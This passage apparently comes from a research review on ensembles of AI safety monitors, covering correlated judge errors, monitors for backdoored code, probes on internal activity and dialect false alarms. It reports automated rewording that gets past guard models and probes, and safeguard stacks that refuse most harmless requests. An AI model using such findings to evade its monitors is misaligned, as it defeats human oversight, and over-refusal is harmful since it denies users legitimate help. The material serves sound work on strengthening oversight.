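Opposite error rates on safe and unsafe requests are weaker evidence that monitors have different blind spots. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that OpenAI's two gpt-oss models made the fewest errors on unsafe requests but the most on safe ones, and interpreted this as a sign that guards have complementary strengths. But a monitor that flags more of everything would show the same pattern.

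Combining monitors helps little when each one can barely tell harmful text from harmless text. All three guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested were close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Even if the models' errors in romanised Hindi were independent, flagging every sentence that at least one of them flagged would catch 78% of the hateful sentences but also flag 73% of the harmless sentences that resemble them.

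A vote can't cancel out a bias that most of the voters share, either. Four of the five AI judges that Soumik tested, from three different companies, strongly preferred answers formatted in markdown.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes for k judges:

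n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges on this panel count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected by chance. The panel was wrong 9% of the time even when it was unanimous, so agreement among monitors is not strong proof that a verdict is right.

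Weighting the judges' votes by their estimated reliability made little difference. Across four datasets, all but one of these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The exception was unstable: it did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 on a test with clearer right answers, where the task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

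Other tasks show similar overlap:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
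- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

In the legal test, nobody could tell which model was right without knowing the answer. An operator of harm monitors has an advantage, because they can flag a text whenever any monitor does, and so catch harm that only one monitor detects. But one mistaken monitor is then enough to cause a false alarm. None of these studies measured errors caused by style, which could be more or less correlated across monitors than errors in general.

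### What combined monitors gained in tests

Developers already combine monitors. *AILuminate* (2025), for example, describes a safety benchmark that scores chatbots' replies with an ensemble of guard models and general language models.

The clearest gains come from monitors that look for sabotage in code. Koran and colleagues (2026) built twelve monitors from GPT-4.1-mini by varying the instructions and training. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) reports that 94.6% of the diverse five-monitor ensembles the team tested outperformed a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. The team's best diverse ensemble of three gained 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor. But the diverse ensembles of five did not consistently outperform GPT-5.1, a much stronger single model.

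Jha then tested 24 open models from nine families on 172 programs with hidden backdoors and 1,203 honest ones. The score measured how well each monitor ranked backdoored code above honest code at false-alarm rates of up to 10%, where random guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The monitors scored between 0.03 and 0.80. Averaging the scores of two or three monitors helped less when the monitors were better. Pairing a monitor with one from another family worked no better than pairing it with an equally skilled one from the same family.

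Operators might try to build a good ensemble by choosing monitors that rarely agree. Jha found that agreement on the backdoored programs hardly predicted how much a pair gained over its better member (a correlation of 0.05). To explain this, Jha split the score that monitor m gives program i into two parts:

s_m(i) = λ_m · d(i) + e_m(i)

Here d(i) is how easy the backdoor is to detect, λ_m is how closely the monitor's score follows d(i), and e_m(i) is the monitor's own error. Good monitors agree because they detect the same backdoors. Weak monitors often disagree because each makes different mistakes, so low agreement can mean that the monitors are weak. None of the methods Jha tried for choosing monitors by their correlations beat the best single monitor on new data.

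Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a more varied combination of defenses on Vicuna-7B, an older chat model. The defenses were a guard model, two filters that read only the wording, two classifiers that read the chat model's internal activity, and two methods that change how the chat model receives or answers a prompt. An automated search rewrote 100 harmful requests to get past each setup. The table shows how often a harmful answer resulted, which depends on the chat model's own refusals as well as on the monitors. The last column covers 100 harmless requests chosen to resemble the harmful ones.

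| Setup | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model added | 3% | 26% |
| The six other safeguards added | 57% | 82% |
| All seven added | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model did not measurably improve safety, and it more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. Part of this increase comes from combining verdicts, since refusing whenever any safeguard refused on its own would have blocked 60% of the harmless requests. The rest comes from safeguards that alter the prompt or the answer and so affect one another.

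The experiment also shows that testing monitors separately can make the combination look safer than it is. From the six weaker safeguards' separate results, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted that 47% of the harmful requests would get past all six, but a search aimed at the whole combination succeeded with 57%. A policy trained against several monitors would likewise be rewarded for finding texts that all of them miss.

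Correlations between safeguards need a baseline. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, successful attacks had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. But two separate searches against the unprotected chat model had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the safeguards share a particular weakness.

### How false alarms add up for dialect speakers

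If a system flags a text whenever any of its monitors does, its false-alarm rate for each group of speakers is at least as high as the worst monitor's rate for that group. Kim and colleagues didn't publish how often their three monitors flagged the same harmless prompts, but the monitors' separate rates set limits on the combined rate. The lower limit in the table assumes that the false alarms overlap as much as possible, and the upper limit assumes that they never overlap.

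| Variety of English | False alarms if any monitor can flag | False alarms if two of three must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6–19.6% | At most 4.0% |
| African American | 32.4–40.5% | At most 8.2% |
| Chicano | 43.8–46.8% | At most 3.0% |
| Singaporean | 21.3–30.2% | At most 8.9% |
| Indian | 15.7–17.2% | At most 1.5% |
| Jamaican | 8.0–14.7% | At most 6.6% |

If a prompt is flagged whenever any of the three monitors flags it, the share of harmless prompts flagged would be at least 24 percentage points higher in Chicano English than in standard English, even though two of the monitors rarely flag harmless Chicano English prompts. The same rule reduces misses. OpenAI's service caught fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English, but the three monitors together would catch at least the 73% of harmful Jamaican English prompts that NSFW-T catches.

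Requiring two flags would remove most of the false alarms, because NSFW-T could no longer block a prompt on its own. But the combination would then catch at most 67% of harmful prompts in standard English, less than the 72% NSFW-T catches alone. An operator could instead keep the first rule and raise NSFW-T's threshold, or send prompts that only NSFW-T flags to a human reviewer.

### Monitors that read internal activity

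A monitor can also read a model's internal activity while the model processes a text. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Such a monitor might detect harm regardless of wording if the model represents meaning similarly across styles. In tests by Klerings and colleagues, internal activity revealed harm about equally well in every grammatical form, though not very accurately.

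*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers some support from other languages. It tested three chat models in languages with little training data, using a learned harm classifier to decide when to push the models towards refusing. For Qwen, most of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had classified as harmful but the model still didn't refuse, so a monitor could have blocked them. For Gemma, the classifier missed most of the requests behind the remaining failures, though the paper suggests that a better threshold would fix most of these misses.

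A monitor's internal activity can also reveal harm that its verdict misses. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained probes on the activity of guard models, using examples labelled under an operator's own rules. The probes detected some violations the guards had missed, including violations of a rule the guards had not been trained on. The study did not test the effect of writing style.

Under deliberate rewording, however, a probe can do much worse than a monitor that reads the text. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93 and blocked 89% of the original harmful requests. It blocked none of the requests that the search rewrote to evade it, while the guard model blocked 96% of those rewritten to evade it. The probe blocked only 30 of 800 rewritten prompts, even though the search had aimed most of them at other safeguards or at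 the unprotected model. A similar probe on Llama 2, a chat model that refuses more readily, blocked 49% of the rewritten requests, so a probe's performance depends on the model whose activity it reads.

Probes can also learn to detect style instead of harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed's other probe, which read an earlier layer, distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. LatentGuard also works on an internal representation of the text, yet it raised about twice as many false alarms in African American English as in standard English.

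### Monitors that read results and actions

A monitor can be much less affected by a request's wording if it checks what the request produces. Kim and colleagues ran image classifiers on pictures generated from the same prompts in standard English and in dialect. One classifier's average score changed by at most 1.6 points on a 100-point scale in any dialect.

But a stable score doesn't make the classifier a good monitor. Pictures from harmful standard English prompts scored only 9.6 on average, so at most 19% can have scored above its threshold of 50. Either the classifier missed much of the harm or the image generator often failed to depict it. Nobody checked the pictures by hand. Checking pictures also takes more computation, because the system has to generate each one before it can block it.

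For AI agents, the equivalent is to read the agent's actions. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, rewording the user's request had little effect on most monitors. Those monitors still read the request, however, so this is indirect evidence about monitors that read only actions.

Jha's monitors come closer, because they read code with all comments removed, so an AI model couldn't influence their verdicts with reassuring comments. But comments in this dataset often named the backdoor outright, so removing them also removed useful evidence. Jha also didn't test whether the style of the code itself, such as the choice of variable names, affects the monitors.

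Actions also reveal little about a model's reasons, and monitors in OpenAI's tests usually did better when they could read the model's reasoning too. Threats and insults do their harm through words, so a monitor has to read the words to detect them.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes separate checks on a robot's decisions and on its movements. The check on movements is the last defence against physical harm. The check on decisions can stop one that is physically safe but inappropriate in context. The paper warns that a monitor built on the same kind of model as the robot's control system may fail in the same situations. An action monitor that relies on a language model can miss the same problems as the agent it watches, even if it never reads the agent's words.
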